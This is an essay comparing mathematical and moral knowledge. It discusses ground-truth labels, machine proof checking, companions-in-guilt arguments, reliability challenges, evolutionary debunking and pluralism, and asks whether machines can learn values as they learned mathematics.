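# Mathematics and Morality as Domains Without Perceptual Ground Truth: Proof, Verification and the Learning of Values

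## Why neither mathematics nor ethics can be checked by looking

People hold firm beliefs about mathematics and ethics that they did not get by observation and that observation seems unable to overturn. Philosophers have compared the two subjects since Plato, who likened knowledge of the Good to knowledge of geometry, and they have drawn opposite conclusions from the comparison. *Moral Epistemology* (Clarke-Doane, 2014) begins with two examples. James Rachels wrote that mathematics has proofs, but that no method so familiar gives us access to moral facts. Hilary Putnam thought the arguments against objective truth were virtually identical in the two subjects, and complained that philosophers who reject them for mathematics often accept them for ethics. Computer programs now prove theorems that defeated mathematicians for decades, even though they cannot check those theorems by observation,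 and some people therefore hope that programs could learn values too.

Of the claims "there is a cat in this picture", "119 is not prime" and "it was wrong to break that promise", only the first can be checked by looking. If the animal in the picture is a small dog, anyone with good eyesight can see that the claim is false.

The number 119 is not prime, because a prime is a whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide, and 7 × 17 = 119. Laying out 7 rows of 17 pebbles and counting them can help a person see that the product is 119, but the count doesn't make the answer right. If it came to 118, people would count again rather than revise the arithmetic.

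Witnesses can say that Anna made the promise, that she broke it and that her friend lost money. But two people could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether she did wrong, and it is hard to say what either of them could look at to settle the matter. Clarke-Doane locates the difficulty in the step from "the act had this feature" to "the act was wrong". Evidence bears on whether the act had the feature, while we seem to reach the step itself by reflection. He cites Sarah McGrath's remark that nobody designs crucial experiments to discover what people ought to do. The question throughout the comparison is whether anything could settle the case of the promise as a multiplication settles the case of 119.

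### What makes a label right

In machine learning, a *label* is the answer attached to an example, such as the word "cat" to a photograph, so that a program can learn to answer correctly on new examples. Researchers call the answers they treat as correct "ground truth". Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, trace the term to remote sensing in the 1960s, where it meant measurements taken at ground level rather than from a distance. *Perceptual ground truth* is an observable fact that settles whether a label is right. The photograph of the cat has it, unlike the number 119 and the promise.

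Högberg and colleagues would object even to the cat, because they hold that people construct every ground truth. In one of their examples, a team sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and trained a classifier that was right 74% of the time. When the team regrouped the same pixels into 5 coarser types, a new classifier reached 92%. Which set of labels is right depends on what the map is for. In another example, a widely used mushroom dataset puts mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class, with no record of which ones they were. These examples show that people choose the question, but not that they choose the answer, since a harmless mushroom is still harmless when the dataset lists it as poisonous.

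A label can be *evidence* of a fact that holds whatever the labeller thinks, as with the mushroom. It can also be *constitutive*, meaning that giving the label makes the answer correct. When a festival jury votes for a film, the vote makes that film the winner, so the jury cannot be mistaken about which film won. The vote is only evidence about which film was best, and the jury can be wrong about that.

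Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, use equations to make a closely related distinction. For tasks such as recognising objects, they write the label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* as Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + εᵢⱼₜ, where μⱼ is the item's one true value and εᵢⱼₜ is error. For tasks such as judging whether a remark is offensive, they let the true value vary with the person, so that μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is the annotator's stable way of reading the item. Even then, people can get their own answer wrong. In the dataset the researchers analysed, four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. Two months later, they reviewed answers without knowing who had given them, and sometimes rejected their own.

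The researchers also propose a test for how a task behaves. If disagreement is concentrated on the same items whoever labels them, the task behaves as though it had one shared truth; if disagreement depends on who the annotators are, it behaves as though each annotator had their own. The test is useful for someone building a dataset, but it measures only the pattern of agreement. A panel from a slaveholding society might have agreed almost perfectly that slavery was permissible, which would have made the task look like object recognition without showing whether the panel was right.

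Training on human preferences mixes the two kinds of label. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training rewards the kind of answer they prefer. A contractor's choice constitutes that contractor's preference, but it is at most evidence of which answer is better, and the quality of that evidence depends on who is choosing. Högberg and colleagues note that 40 contractors supplied the judgments used to align one version of the language model GPT-3, and that the researchers who employed these contractors called them "clearly not representative" of the people the model would affect.

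How someone interprets a moral label depends on their view of moral truth. *Moral realism* is the view that moral claims are true or false independently of what anyone thinks, and that some of the substantive ones are true. *Mathematical realism* is the same view about mathematical claims. For a moral realist, a label can only be evidence of what is right. Someone who thinks that people's attitudes determine what is right could treat the results of a suitable survey as the ground truth itself, though they would still have to say whose attitudes count, and after how much reflection. Realism also faces a problem about knowledge. Paul Benacerraf and Hartry Field asked how anyone could come to know facts about abstract objects such as numbers, and J. L. Mackie asked much the same about moral facts.

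### The analogy and the objection

The hope that machines could learn values rests on an argument by analogy:

1. Mathematics has no perceptual ground truth.
2. Machines have learned mathematics well.
3. So the lack of perceptual ground truth does not by itself stop machines from learning a subject.
4. Ethics lacks perceptual ground truth too, and that lack does not by itself stop machines from learning values.

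Gilbert Harman, whom Clarke-Doane discusses, argued that observation supports mathematics indirectly, because physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe but never seem to need moral principles. If Harman is right, this support extends only to the mathematics that physics uses. It hardly helps with open problems, since no instrument reading can show whether a conjecture about primes is true.

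The evidence that machines have learned mathematics is now strong. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had settled whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, a question open for roughly 90 years. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is technically correct but have learned very little from it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the primes. A day later, the organisations behind Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, declared "full confidence" in the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge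 solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

That last detail is where the objection starts. A *verifier* is a procedure that decides whether an answer is correct without relying on anyone's opinion of that answer. Multiplying 7 by 17 is a small verifier, and a program that checks proofs is a large one. The objection runs:

1. Machines learned mathematics with the help of a verifier, namely proof.
2. Ethics has no verifier of this kind.
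3. So success in mathematics gives little reason to expect that machines can learn values.

Both arguments could be sound, because the analogy removes only one obstacle and the objection concerns another, which may be the one that matters. To weigh them, we need to know exactly what a proof checks, and we need experiments to show how much of the machines' success came from checking.

### Axioms, derivation, statement

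We can prove that there are infinitely many primes by taking any finite list of primes, multiplying them together and adding 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so every prime factor of the result is missing from the list, and no finite list contains every prime. This is an *informal proof*, the kind that mathematicians publish, written for human readers with routine steps left out. The step left out here is that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor.

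A *formal proof* states every step, and each step follows a stated rule, so a computer can check it. Clarke-Doane notes in *Mathematics and Metaphilosophy* that formal proofs of mainstream theorems are typically too long for a person to comprehend, and that some explanation is needed of how experts can tell from an informal argument that a formal proof exists. A formal proof can also differ from the informal argument published with it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported that a Cambridge team found a mismatch between OpenAI's formal proof about fluids and the accompanying paper, though the team's leader thinks the formal proof does solve the problem.

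A proof starts from *axioms*, which are statements that mathematicians take as given and use to derive theorems. A theorem is true as its readers understand it only if the axioms and the derivation are correct and the formal statement matches what people meant by it.

A proof shows that the theorem is true if the axioms are. The missing step about prime factors usually rests on mathematical induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every natural number has it. Few people doubt this, but Clarke-Doane cites the mathematician Edward Nelson, who rejected it. Nelson could find no error in the usual proof and still not accept its conclusion. Software does not settle whether to accept an axiom. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* names three standard ones that users should expect to see and warns that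 a theorem relying on any additional axiom is only as sound as that axiom.

The derivation is the part that a machine can settle. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) asked how anybody could believe a formal proof too long to read. He proposed that readers understand a simple checking program, far shorter than the proof, and rely on its result. Lean has a small core of this kind, called the *kernel*, which accepted Alpöge's proof of about 17 million lines.

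Pollack distinguished the question of whether something is a derivation from the question of which theorem it derives. He argued that a machine cannot answer the second, because it means comparing a formal statement with an informal one. A reader must still read the formal statement, the definitions inside it and any assumptions. For example, a careless translator might turn "for every number there is a larger prime" into "for some number there is a larger prime". A checker will accept a proof of the new sentence, since 2 is a prime larger than 0, but the sentence does not show that there are infinitely many primes.

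Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, study such errors in the output of language models that translate mathematics into Lean. They count a formal statement F as faithful, up to a tolerance ε, if Pr[T ⊢ F ↔ I] ≥ 1 − ε. This means F must be provably equivalent, within the background theory T, to nearly all the formal versions I that competent mathematicians would accept as saying what the original says. Equivalence is a logical question, but the definition also depends on human judgment about which versions are acceptable. That judgment is harder because a statement takes part of its meaning from the surrounding text and from unwritten conventions, as Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) stress in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*.

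The people who examined the Riemann proof checked the derivation separately from the statement it proves. Several checking programs accepted the derivation. Two independent tools then compared the statement in the code with the standard formulation of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, according to ASCII.jp's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か*. That comparison is mechanical, but somebody still has to read Mathlib's formulation and agree that it is what Riemann meant. The Lean Language Reference lists human error in the trusted statement among the risks that remain after even the strictest check it describes.

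Checking a proof verifies the derivation, but people must still judge the axioms and the meaning of the statement. A moral argument has the same parts. For example, one might argue that breaking a promise is wrong unless the person who received it has released you, that Anna broke a promise to a friend who had not released her, and that she therefore did wrong. A computer could check that derivation instantly, and Anna's defenders will not dispute it. They will dispute the axiom, saying that it needs another exception because she was driving a stranger to hospital, or the meaning of "promise", saying that what she told her friend was never one.

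If moral arguments have derivations too, the claim that ethics has nothing like proof is too strong. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, concludes that mathematical beliefs have no better claim to being provable than moral ones. Others reject the comparison, including Gill in *Morality is not like mathematics*. Gill argues that neither its early modern defenders nor its recent ones, Clarke-Doane included, establish the similarities that matter. Even so, a weaker version of the claim about proof holds. Mathematicians overwhelmingly work on what follows from axioms, as Clarke-Doane himself observes, and few of them have a serious view about which axioms are true. Checking derivations therefore covers most of what they do. If moral disputes are mostly about principles and the meaning of words, the same check covers little of ethics, and a machine trained on it would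 learn to argue consistently from whatever principles it had.

Several kinds of evidence bear on this, and they can establish different things. Philosophical argument can show whether an objection to moral belief applies equally to mathematical belief, but if it does, both remain open to doubt. Formal logic can show exactly what a checker can certify and where a moral argument needs a premise that no checker supplies. Surveys and experiments on mathematicians and ethicists measure how far experts agree, which is evidence of truth only if something other than shared training explains the agreement. Case histories of errors and disputes show whether the axioms, the derivation or the statement failed, although they over-represent the failures that somebody noticed. Training experiments on language models address the practical question most directly, since they can compare learning with and without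 a verifier. They are weakest on the moral side, where the score used to measure improvement is itself a label supplied by a person or another model.

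## Philosophical argument: do moral and mathematical beliefs face the same challenge?

People who doubt that there are moral facts usually give a reason, such as that moral disagreements never end or that nobody has a sense organ for wrongness. A defender of moral facts can reply that the same reason would also discredit something the doubter accepts, such as arithmetic, even without finding the flaw in it. Philosophers call this a *companions-in-guilt argument*. The name comes from J. L. Mackie, whose 1977 "argument from queerness" was that moral facts would have to be so unlike the other facts we accept that we should not believe in them. He suggested that his opponents' best move was "to look for companions in guilt", meaning other facts that are just as strange and that few people want to give up.

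Cowie and Rowland, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book about such arguments, divide them into two claims, and an argument of this kind works only if both hold. The companionship claim is that the objection to morality really would apply to the other domain. The costliness claim is that giving up the other domain is too high a price. With mathematics as the companion, the argument runs:

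1. If this objection refutes moral knowledge, it refutes mathematical knowledge too.
2. We do have mathematical knowledge.
3. So this objection does not refute moral knowledge.

A doubter can resist the argument by finding a relevant difference between the two domains, or by giving up mathematical knowledge as well. The philosopher Hartry Field already gives up much of mathematical knowledge. He thinks that standard mathematics, taken literally, is false because there are no numbers or sets, and he has tried to show that physics could do without them. Someone who agrees with Field can accept the first premise and reject the second.

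Cowie and Rowland point out that even a successful argument of this kind shows only that the objection fails, not where it fails, and gives no positive reason to believe any moral claim. In *Companions in guilt*, Lillehammer (2019) distinguishes arguments by entailment from arguments by analogy. In an argument by entailment, the other domain depends on morality, as science would if scientists could not theorise without presupposing some moral judgment. The comparison with mathematics is an argument by analogy, so its strength depends on how similar mathematics and morality are.

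In *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work*, Cowie considers arguments that defend morality by comparing it to facts about what we ought to believe. He finds a tension between the claim that the two are alike and the claim that there are such facts about belief. A similar worry applies to mathematics, because morality may lack whatever reassures us about mathematical beliefs, and proof is the obvious candidate.

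### Does proof make the difference?

James Rachels's remark about proof denies that moral and mathematical beliefs face the same challenge. Clarke-Doane replies that we can also derive moral conclusions from principles, as in the argument about Anna's broken promise, and that derivations in both subjects assume their axioms.

Rachels could answer that the axioms of mathematics are self-evident and moral principles are not. But Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1907 that axioms are often more doubtful than the theorems they imply. One example is the axiom of replacement in set theory, which is roughly that if you replace each member of a set with something else according to a definable rule, the results also form a set. Few people would call this obvious, and Clarke-Doane thinks it is plausible mainly because of what mathematicians can prove with it.

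Some mathematical claims, such as 1 + 1 = 2, seem beyond dispute, and so does the moral claim that it is wrong to burn babies for fun. But in both subjects, the claims that everyone accepts are too few to settle which general theory is right. Edward Nelson, who rejected mathematical induction, could accept that 1 + 1 = 2, and philosophers who disagree about almost everything else in ethics can agree that burning babies for fun is wrong.

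This reply refutes the idea that proof justifies the starting points, but it doesn't show that mathematicians and moral philosophers have equally good grounds for theirs. That is because Clarke-Doane's alternative to proof is reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of particular judgments and general principles, and people might do that better in one subject than in the other.

### Does science make the difference?

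Gilbert Harman also argues that moral and mathematical beliefs don't face the same challenge, because physicists need mathematics but not moral principles. His claim about mathematics rests on the indispensability argument, which philosophers credit to W. V. O. Quine and Hilary Putnam. According to this argument, we have evidence for any hypothesis that our best scientific theories use. Those theories use mathematics, so we have evidence for it, much as we have evidence for electrons.

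Both halves are open to dispute. A mathematical function can help describe the Moon's orbit, but it does not push or pull the Moon, and Field thinks a better theory would include only things that affect the Moon's behaviour. Clarke-Doane adds that physicists demand evidence before they accept a new particle but introduce new functions freely, which would be strange if observation supported functions in the way it supports particles. On the moral side, some philosophers have suggested that the badness of slavery helps explain the rise of abolitionism. Clarke-Doane finds such examples weak because there are obvious explanations without moral facts, whereas physicists usually have no attractive explanation without mathematics.

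Even if the contrast holds, it gives little support to the mathematics that physicists never use. Scientists could plausibly do without the axiom of replacement, and Quine himself dismissed higher set theory as "mathematical recreation".

Clarke-Doane's *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality* (2015) points out another limit to the contrast by separating two challenges. The *justificatory challenge* is to give grounds for the beliefs in a domain, and the *reliability challenge* is to explain how those beliefs come to match the facts. People can meet one without meeting the other. Our ancestors had good grounds for trusting their eyes long before anybody could explain how eyes work. Similarly, the success of physics may give us grounds for believing in numbers without explaining how people came to be right about them. Mark Colyvan has argued that Quine answered both challenges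 at once, since we test our whole system of beliefs against experience. Clarke-Doane thinks this confuses the two, because the tests do not reveal any connection between our beliefs and the mathematical facts.

### How could the beliefs match the facts?

The reliability challenge grew out of a 1973 paper by Paul Benacerraf. He assumed that a person can know a claim only if some causal link connects the person to the things the claim is about. If "2 is prime" is about the number 2, and the number 2 causes nothing, it is hard to see how anyone could know that 2 is prime.

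*What Is the Benacerraf Problem?* (Clarke-Doane, 2016) explains why few philosophers still accept this version. Alvin Goldman, who devised the causal theory of knowledge, meant it to apply only to empirical claims. The theory doesn't work well even for those, because we know general truths, and truths about distant events, without the causal links it requires.

In 1989 Field restated the problem without relying on any theory of knowledge. He granted that numbers exist, that the standard theories of them are true and that we have reasons to believe those theories. He then asked how our beliefs about such remote objects could reflect the facts so well. Field did not require that we already have an explanation, but he argued that if explaining the match seems impossible in principle, our reasons for believing in the objects lose their force.

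*Our Reliability Is in Principle Explainable* (Baras, 2016) uses coins to illustrate the demand for an explanation. If you flip a fair coin 100 times and get a jumble of heads and tails, that exact sequence had a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but it needs no special explanation, because some sequence had to come up. If you flip two coins 100 times each and both produce the same jumble, the probability of a match was also 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but now you would suspect that something connects the coins. For a realist, mathematicians' beliefs and mathematical facts are like the two coins, because they match even though neither causes the other.

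Sharon Street and Richard Joyce later strengthened Mackie's version of the worry by explaining moral beliefs without appealing to moral facts. Creatures that thought it good to kill their young would leave few descendants, so evolution would favour creatures that thought it bad, whether or not it really is bad. Darwin imagined that if people were reared under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Street argues that if natural selection shaped our moral beliefs without regard to their truth, a moral realist must suppose that we reached the truth by luck. Philosophers call such arguments *evolutionary debunking arguments*.

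Joyce thinks that arithmetic does not face the same challenge as morality. Natural selection may have given us the belief that 1 + 1 = 2, but any reasonable explanation of why that belief was useful assumes that 1 + 1 does equal 2. An explanation of why moral beliefs were useful does not have to assume that they are true. If Joyce is right, a skeptic can use this difference to doubt moral beliefs without also doubting mathematical ones.

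Clarke-Doane argues that the difference Joyce points to does not help, for two reasons. First, we can use logic alone to explain why arithmetic was useful. Suppose there is a wolf behind the rock and a different wolf behind the tree. An animal that prepares for only one wolf is in danger, and we can describe that danger without referring to numbers. Second, even if arithmetic appears in every explanation of our arithmetical beliefs, this is only because scientists assume arithmetic in every explanation they give. They also assume logic in every explanation, and nobody thinks this explains how we came to be reliable about logic.

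### The search for a shared principle

In 2014 Clarke-Doane looked for a principle that would raise the reliability challenge for both mathematics and morality, but not for things we plainly know. Each candidate identifies a kind of belief whose reliability seems impossible in principle to explain.

Numbers cause nothing, and neither do their properties, such as being prime. A principle restricted to beliefs in which both the object and the property cause nothing applies to mathematics but not to morality, because a moral belief such as "Osama bin Laden is wicked" is about a person, and people cause things.

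The fact that a property causes nothing does not seem enough to create the problem. Wickedness may be such a property, but so may being a restaurant. We might say that people sat down to eat because the place was a restaurant, but we could explain their behaviour just as well by mentioning the food, the waiters and the payment. Nobody concludes from this that we cannot explain how people recognise restaurants.

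Clarke-Doane imagines someone, George, who believes that the Diner is a restaurant. We can explain his belief because whether something is a restaurant depends on facts that have effects. If the Diner were not a restaurant, people would not pay to be served food there, and George would not believe that it was one. We could therefore restrict the principle to properties that do not depend on facts with effects, but then it would apply to neither morality nor mathematics. Nearly everyone agrees that two acts cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other respect, and mathematical facts do not vary at all.

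A more promising principle is that we cannot explain our reliability about properties that cause nothing unless our concepts, together with the causal facts, settle which things have those properties. Once you know who cooks, who serves and who pays, the concept of a restaurant seems to settle whether a place is one. But you could know all the non-moral facts about Anna's promise, understand the word "wrong", and still deny that she did wrong. Street's argument relies on this possibility, since she holds that, as far as concepts go, the normative truth "might be anything". Mathematics seems similar, because Nelson understood what numbers were supposed to be and still rejected induction.

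Clarke-Doane rejects this principle too, again because of restaurants. Some metaphysicians believe that there are no restaurants, only particles arranged in certain ways. We can understand this view even if we think it is mistaken, so our concepts do not guarantee that there are any restaurants. He argues that a doubt about whether anything has a property is no less serious than a doubt about which things have it, because we can turn one into the other. For example, someone might hold that the concept of a set guarantees that every set can be well-ordered, meaning arranged so that each part of it has a first member. Someone who doubts this could then wonder whether there are any sets, or only set-like things, some of which cannot be well-ordered. If the two doubts are equally serious, the principle applies to restaurants after all, and we should reject it.

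He tentatively concluded that moral realism may not face any challenge as serious as the one Benacerraf and Field raised for mathematics. If so, one might be able to reject mathematical realism on these grounds while keeping moral realism, but not the reverse.

The argument is weakest where it treats the two doubts as equally serious. If the metaphysicians are right about restaurants, we all make the same mistake and can still find a place to eat. If we are mistaken about which acts are wrong, we may be treating people terribly. A philosopher could reasonably say that we need to explain our reliability about morality even if we don't need to explain it about restaurants. Clarke-Doane also wrote in 2016 that the problem does not arise from abstract objects, since Field's demand requires only that the facts be independent of us. If so, it matters much less that moral claims are about people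 and mathematical claims are about numbers, and morality no longer looks better placed than mathematics to meet the challenge.

### Berry's case that mathematics is easier to explain

Sharon Berry's *(Probably) Not Companions in Guilt* (2018) defends the opposite view, that philosophers can reasonably believe in mathematical facts while rejecting moral ones. Berry starts from mathematicians' freedom to choose which structures they study. They could study one that is just like the whole numbers except that it leaves out 17, and sums that would have come to 17 have some other answer, such as 13. The structure would be dull, but what they proved about it would be as true as the theorems of ordinary arithmetic.

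Moral realists do not allow this freedom. Suppose that a community thinks people may break promises whenever it suits them, and that it praises and blames people accordingly. A realist will say that the community is wrong about permissibility, not that it is right about some other subject, "permissibility-for-them". According to what Berry calls the Disagreement Thesis, if two communities appear to disagree about whether an act is permissible, and both use the idea of permissibility to guide action, then they disagree about a single claim.

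A moral realist therefore has to explain how we found the right moral code among all the consistent ones. A mathematical realist only has to explain how mathematicians choose logically coherent descriptions and work out what follows from them, not why we study numbers that include 17.

For arithmetic, the description has to be strong. The first-order axioms of arithmetic are about individual numbers, while the second-order axioms are also about all collections of numbers. If the first-order axioms are consistent, they are true of several different structures, including one in which a coded statement of their consistency is false. The second-order axioms are true of only one structure, apart from differences in labelling, so they fix an answer to every question about whole numbers, even when nobody can prove it. Berry accepts that "logically coherent" must then mean more than that no contradiction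 can be formally derived. No proof checker can fully capture the notion her account relies on.

She still has to explain how people came to be right about logical coherence, and she does so with a simplified story about experience. What actually happens must be possible, so we learn that a complicated pattern of relationships is coherent when we find a real family that fits it. We also learn what is impossible. If an ice-cream bar offers three toppings, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, so nine people cannot all choose different combinations. Someone who thought they could would need to explain why it never happens, why three coins never produce a ninth result, and why the same limit holds for planets and poems. It is much simpler to conclude that a ninth combination is impossible for things of any kind. Creatures that reasoned this way would make better predictions and could extend the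 same methods to cases they had never seen.

Berry considers the objection that we can learn little about the enormous infinite collections in set theory from experience with small ones. She compares this inference to drawing conclusions about birds in Canada from birds in New Mexico. We would get some things right, such as that the birds breathe oxygen, but we would know less about the Canadian birds and be less sure of it. She thinks the same is true in mathematics, where people have fewer and less confident beliefs about very large infinite collections than about whole numbers.

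Her account also avoids one of the limits of Harman's contrast, because it requires only that our ancestors found it useful to reason well about what is possible, not that scientists use a given piece of mathematics. The methods our ancestors acquired can lead to mathematics that has no use.

Berry thinks the nearest attempt at a similar story for moral realism is Kant's, which tries to derive moral requirements from a kind of coherence in practical reasoning. She doubts it works, because an artificial intelligence that cared only about maximising the number of paper clips could be perfectly coherent, yet most moral realists would say it was wrong about morality. Other philosophers suggest that we have a general ability to detect reasons for action. But natural selection would favour noticing that we must go to the river if we want water, and it is hard to see why this would also make us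 good at noticing what we owe to strangers.

Berry concludes that one explanation of our knowledge looks promising in mathematics and its counterpart in ethics does not, so it is not hypocritical to treat the two subjects differently for now. She does not claim to have shown that moral knowledge is impossible, or even that it is harder to explain in the end, since someone may find another explanation of it that has nothing to do with logic. She also leaves part of the mathematical explanation unfinished, because her examples show how we might learn about first-order possibilities, while her account of arithmetic needs second-order ones.

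### What the moral realist can say in reply

The best reply to Berry comes from arguments Clarke-Doane published before her paper appeared. Mathematicians' freedom to choose their subject explains why they would still have been right if they had believed something different. A realist needs such an explanation only if people could easily have believed something different. If our basic moral beliefs were almost inevitable and are true, there may be no lucky match between those beliefs and the moral facts to explain.

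He makes the idea precise with two conditions. Our beliefs are *safe* if we could not easily have had false ones, and *sensitive* if they would have been different if the facts had been different. According to a principle he calls Modal Security, new information can undermine a whole class of beliefs only by giving us reason to doubt that they are both safe and sensitive.

The sensitivity test seems to favour Street and Joyce, since natural selection would have given us the same moral beliefs even if there were no moral facts. Clarke-Doane replies that most realists think basic moral truths could not have been otherwise. If so, there is no possible situation in which those truths are different and our beliefs stay the same. Particular moral judgments pass the test more easily. If Anna had done nothing wrong, something else would have been different, such as her friend having released her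 from the promise, and we would have judged the case differently.

To argue that our moral beliefs are safe, he uses the evolutionary explanation that was supposed to make their truth a coincidence. Let *p* be a basic moral truth, such as that it is wrong to kill one's children for no reason. If *p* is necessary, its probability is 1. If natural selection made it almost certain that we would believe *p*, then the probability that *p* is true and we believe it is close to 1. Baras reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Modal Security. He argues that to explain a striking match we need to show that it was highly probable, and that realists can do this if they can explain why we have our beliefs.

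The reply assumes that our basic moral beliefs are true. This is fair, since Field made the same assumption about mathematics, but the same assumption about astrology would protect astrologers' beliefs too. Clarke-Doane considers an astrologer who claims that the basic truths of astrology are necessary and that people were bound to believe them, and he says we should refuse to grant that the astrologer's beliefs are true. Someone who doubts moral facts could likewise refuse to grant that our moral beliefs are true, and the realist would then have to return to the justificatory challenge.

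The argument from evolution also protects only beliefs that nearly everyone shares. It may show that we could not easily have approved of killing our own children. But it leaves open whether we could easily have had different beliefs about promises, punishment or how much we owe to foreigners, and societies have disagreed about all three. Clarke-Doane accepts that a cultural history of our moral beliefs could undermine them by showing how easily they might have been different. Berry's explanation does better on this point, because it allows a mathematician to choose an unusual subject without being wrong about it.

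In *Coincidence Avoidance and Formulating the Access Problem*, Berry considers a related worry, that Field's official version of the challenge is too easy to answer. She recommends staying closer to his informal complaint that we should avoid theories that leave us with large coincidences. According to Cowie and Rowland, Cowie concludes that debunking arguments are as effective, or as ineffective, against mathematics as against morality, even if we interpret them as demands for explanation rather than as doubts about safety and sensitivity.

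By 2020 Clarke-Doane had moved closer to Berry on mathematics. According to Berry's *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*, Clarke-Doane's book accepts that both subjects may face a real reliability challenge. It holds that the best answer is pluralism, the view that rival theories can each be true, and that this answer plausibly works for mathematics but not for traditional moral realism. Clarke-Doane still does not think that giving up traditional realism solves the moral problem, because if an act is good in one sense and bad in another, we still have to decide whether to do it. Ramon Das replies that mathematical pluralism likewise leaves us with a question about what to believe. *Metaethical Deflationism, Access Worries and Motivationally Grasped Oughts* (Berry 2024) defends a pluralist answer for morality against the objection that the connection between "ought" and action rules it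 out.

*Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath* (Clarke-Doane 2024) restates the view from Clarke-Doane's book that there are many equally real versions of most mathematical structures but only one series of whole numbers. This pluralism therefore can't explain how we come to be right that 119 is not prime. He needs another explanation, such as the safety of our arithmetical beliefs or Berry's account of how we learn what is logically possible.

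## Philosophical argument: disagreement, and whether rival answers can all be right

The argument that our moral beliefs are safe protects only beliefs that nearly everyone shares, and ethics seems to have fewer of these than mathematics. Brian Leiter, a legal philosopher, argues for this difference in *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement* (2010), an essay on Nietzsche for the National Humanities Center. His evidence is that moral philosophers still disagree about foundations, though they have thought hard about the subject and share many other beliefs. Lifelong followers of Kant, who think that some acts are wrong whatever good they produce, and utilitarians, who think that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, do not convert to each other's views. Leiter thinks this persistent disagreement separates moral theory from mathematics "not, perhaps, in kind, but certainly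 in degree".

*more thoughts on argument from moral* (2009) had already concluded that we should doubt whether there are any moral facts, because if there were, people who had looked for them for so long should have agreed about some of the basic ones. Clarke-Doane, then a doctoral student, had objected to this argument in a comment on a blog post by Leiter (2008), doubting that mathematics was any different and wondering whether the argument would "prove too much".

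### Who disagrees about mathematics

Clarke-Doane's later reply relies on mathematicians and logicians who reject principles that textbooks take for granted. Hermann Weyl rejected the least upper bound principle, on which calculus depends, as false "on any interpretation". According to this principle, if a collection of numbers has an upper bound (a number that none of them exceeds), it has a smallest one. For example, 1.5 and 1.42 are both upper bounds for the numbers whose square is less than 2, and the smallest is √2. Edward Nelson rejected both induction and the axiom that every natural number has a successor. George Boolos found nothing unclear in the power set axiom, according to which every set has a set of all its subsets, but he did not think it unreasonable to deny it. Harvey Friedman reported seeing people challenge the existence of 2¹⁰⁰.

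Some of these doubts come from philosophical views about definitions or about what sets are. Clarke-Doane points out that moral views also depend on wider beliefs, such as beliefs about whether God exists.

The dissenters are few, but Clarke-Doane argues that what matters is the proportion of people with a view who disagree, not how many there are. A claim that only 50 people understand and 20 of them reject is no more self-evident than one that everybody understands and 40% reject. Among the few mathematicians who have a view about which axioms are true, disagreement is notorious. Clarke-Doane adds that moral disagreement is easier to explain away than mathematical disagreement, because people's moral views often follow their religion or personal interests. In contrast, it is hard to see what Weyl stood to gain from rejecting a principle of calculus.

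Some mathematicians say that intuitions support axioms as observations support laws of nature. Clarke-Doane and the mathematician Avner Ash reply in *Intuition and Observation* (2023) that almost all scientists agree about the observations, while people who work on the foundations of mathematics openly dispute the intuitions.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks mathematicians agree about everything. It is less convincing as an argument that mathematics and morality are equally disputed, because the people who form views about axioms are unlikely to be typical mathematicians and may have taken up the question because they had doubts. The disputes also differ in their practical effects. Weyl and his opponents could agree about nearly every calculation an engineer might need, whereas a utilitarian and a Kantian can know all the details of a case and still disagree about what to do. The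 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* notes that philosophers dispute how deep such disagreements go and how best to explain them. Even a survey that counted the experts on each side exactly would not show that one side must be wrong.

### Rival geometries

People can disagree about Euclid's parallel postulate without either side being wrong. In its usual modern form, the postulate is that for any straight line and any point not on it, exactly one line through the point never meets the first line. For about two thousand years, mathematicians tried to derive this from Euclid's other assumptions. In the nineteenth century they found that they could instead assume there are many such lines, and that the resulting geometry is consistent if Euclid's is. Euclid's postulate holds on a flat surface. On a surface that curves like a saddle at every point, many lines through the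 point miss the first line, and the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. Two people who give different sums for the angles can both be right if they are describing different spaces. But physicists have to use measurements to find out which geometry fits the space we live in.

Mathematical pluralists treat most of mathematics this way. Mark Balaguer holds that every logically possible mathematical object exists. Joel David Hamkins holds that there are many universes of sets, so a claim such as the continuum hypothesis, which is about the sizes of infinite collections, is true in some and false in others.

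Pluralists can still be realists. In a 2020 chapter, Clarke-Doane compares pluralism with relativity, in which whether two events are simultaneous depends on the frame of reference. Within each frame, there is a fact about whether they are simultaneous that nobody decides, but no frame gives the one true answer. He therefore separates realism from objectivity. A subject is objective, in his sense, if rival answers to its questions cannot both be right. Pluralists say that the parallel postulate is about something real but that whether it is true is not an objective question.

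Pluralism makes the reliability challenge much easier to meet, for the same reason that Berry's account does. Mathematicians who had started from other consistent axioms would almost always have been right too, so they only needed to avoid contradiction.

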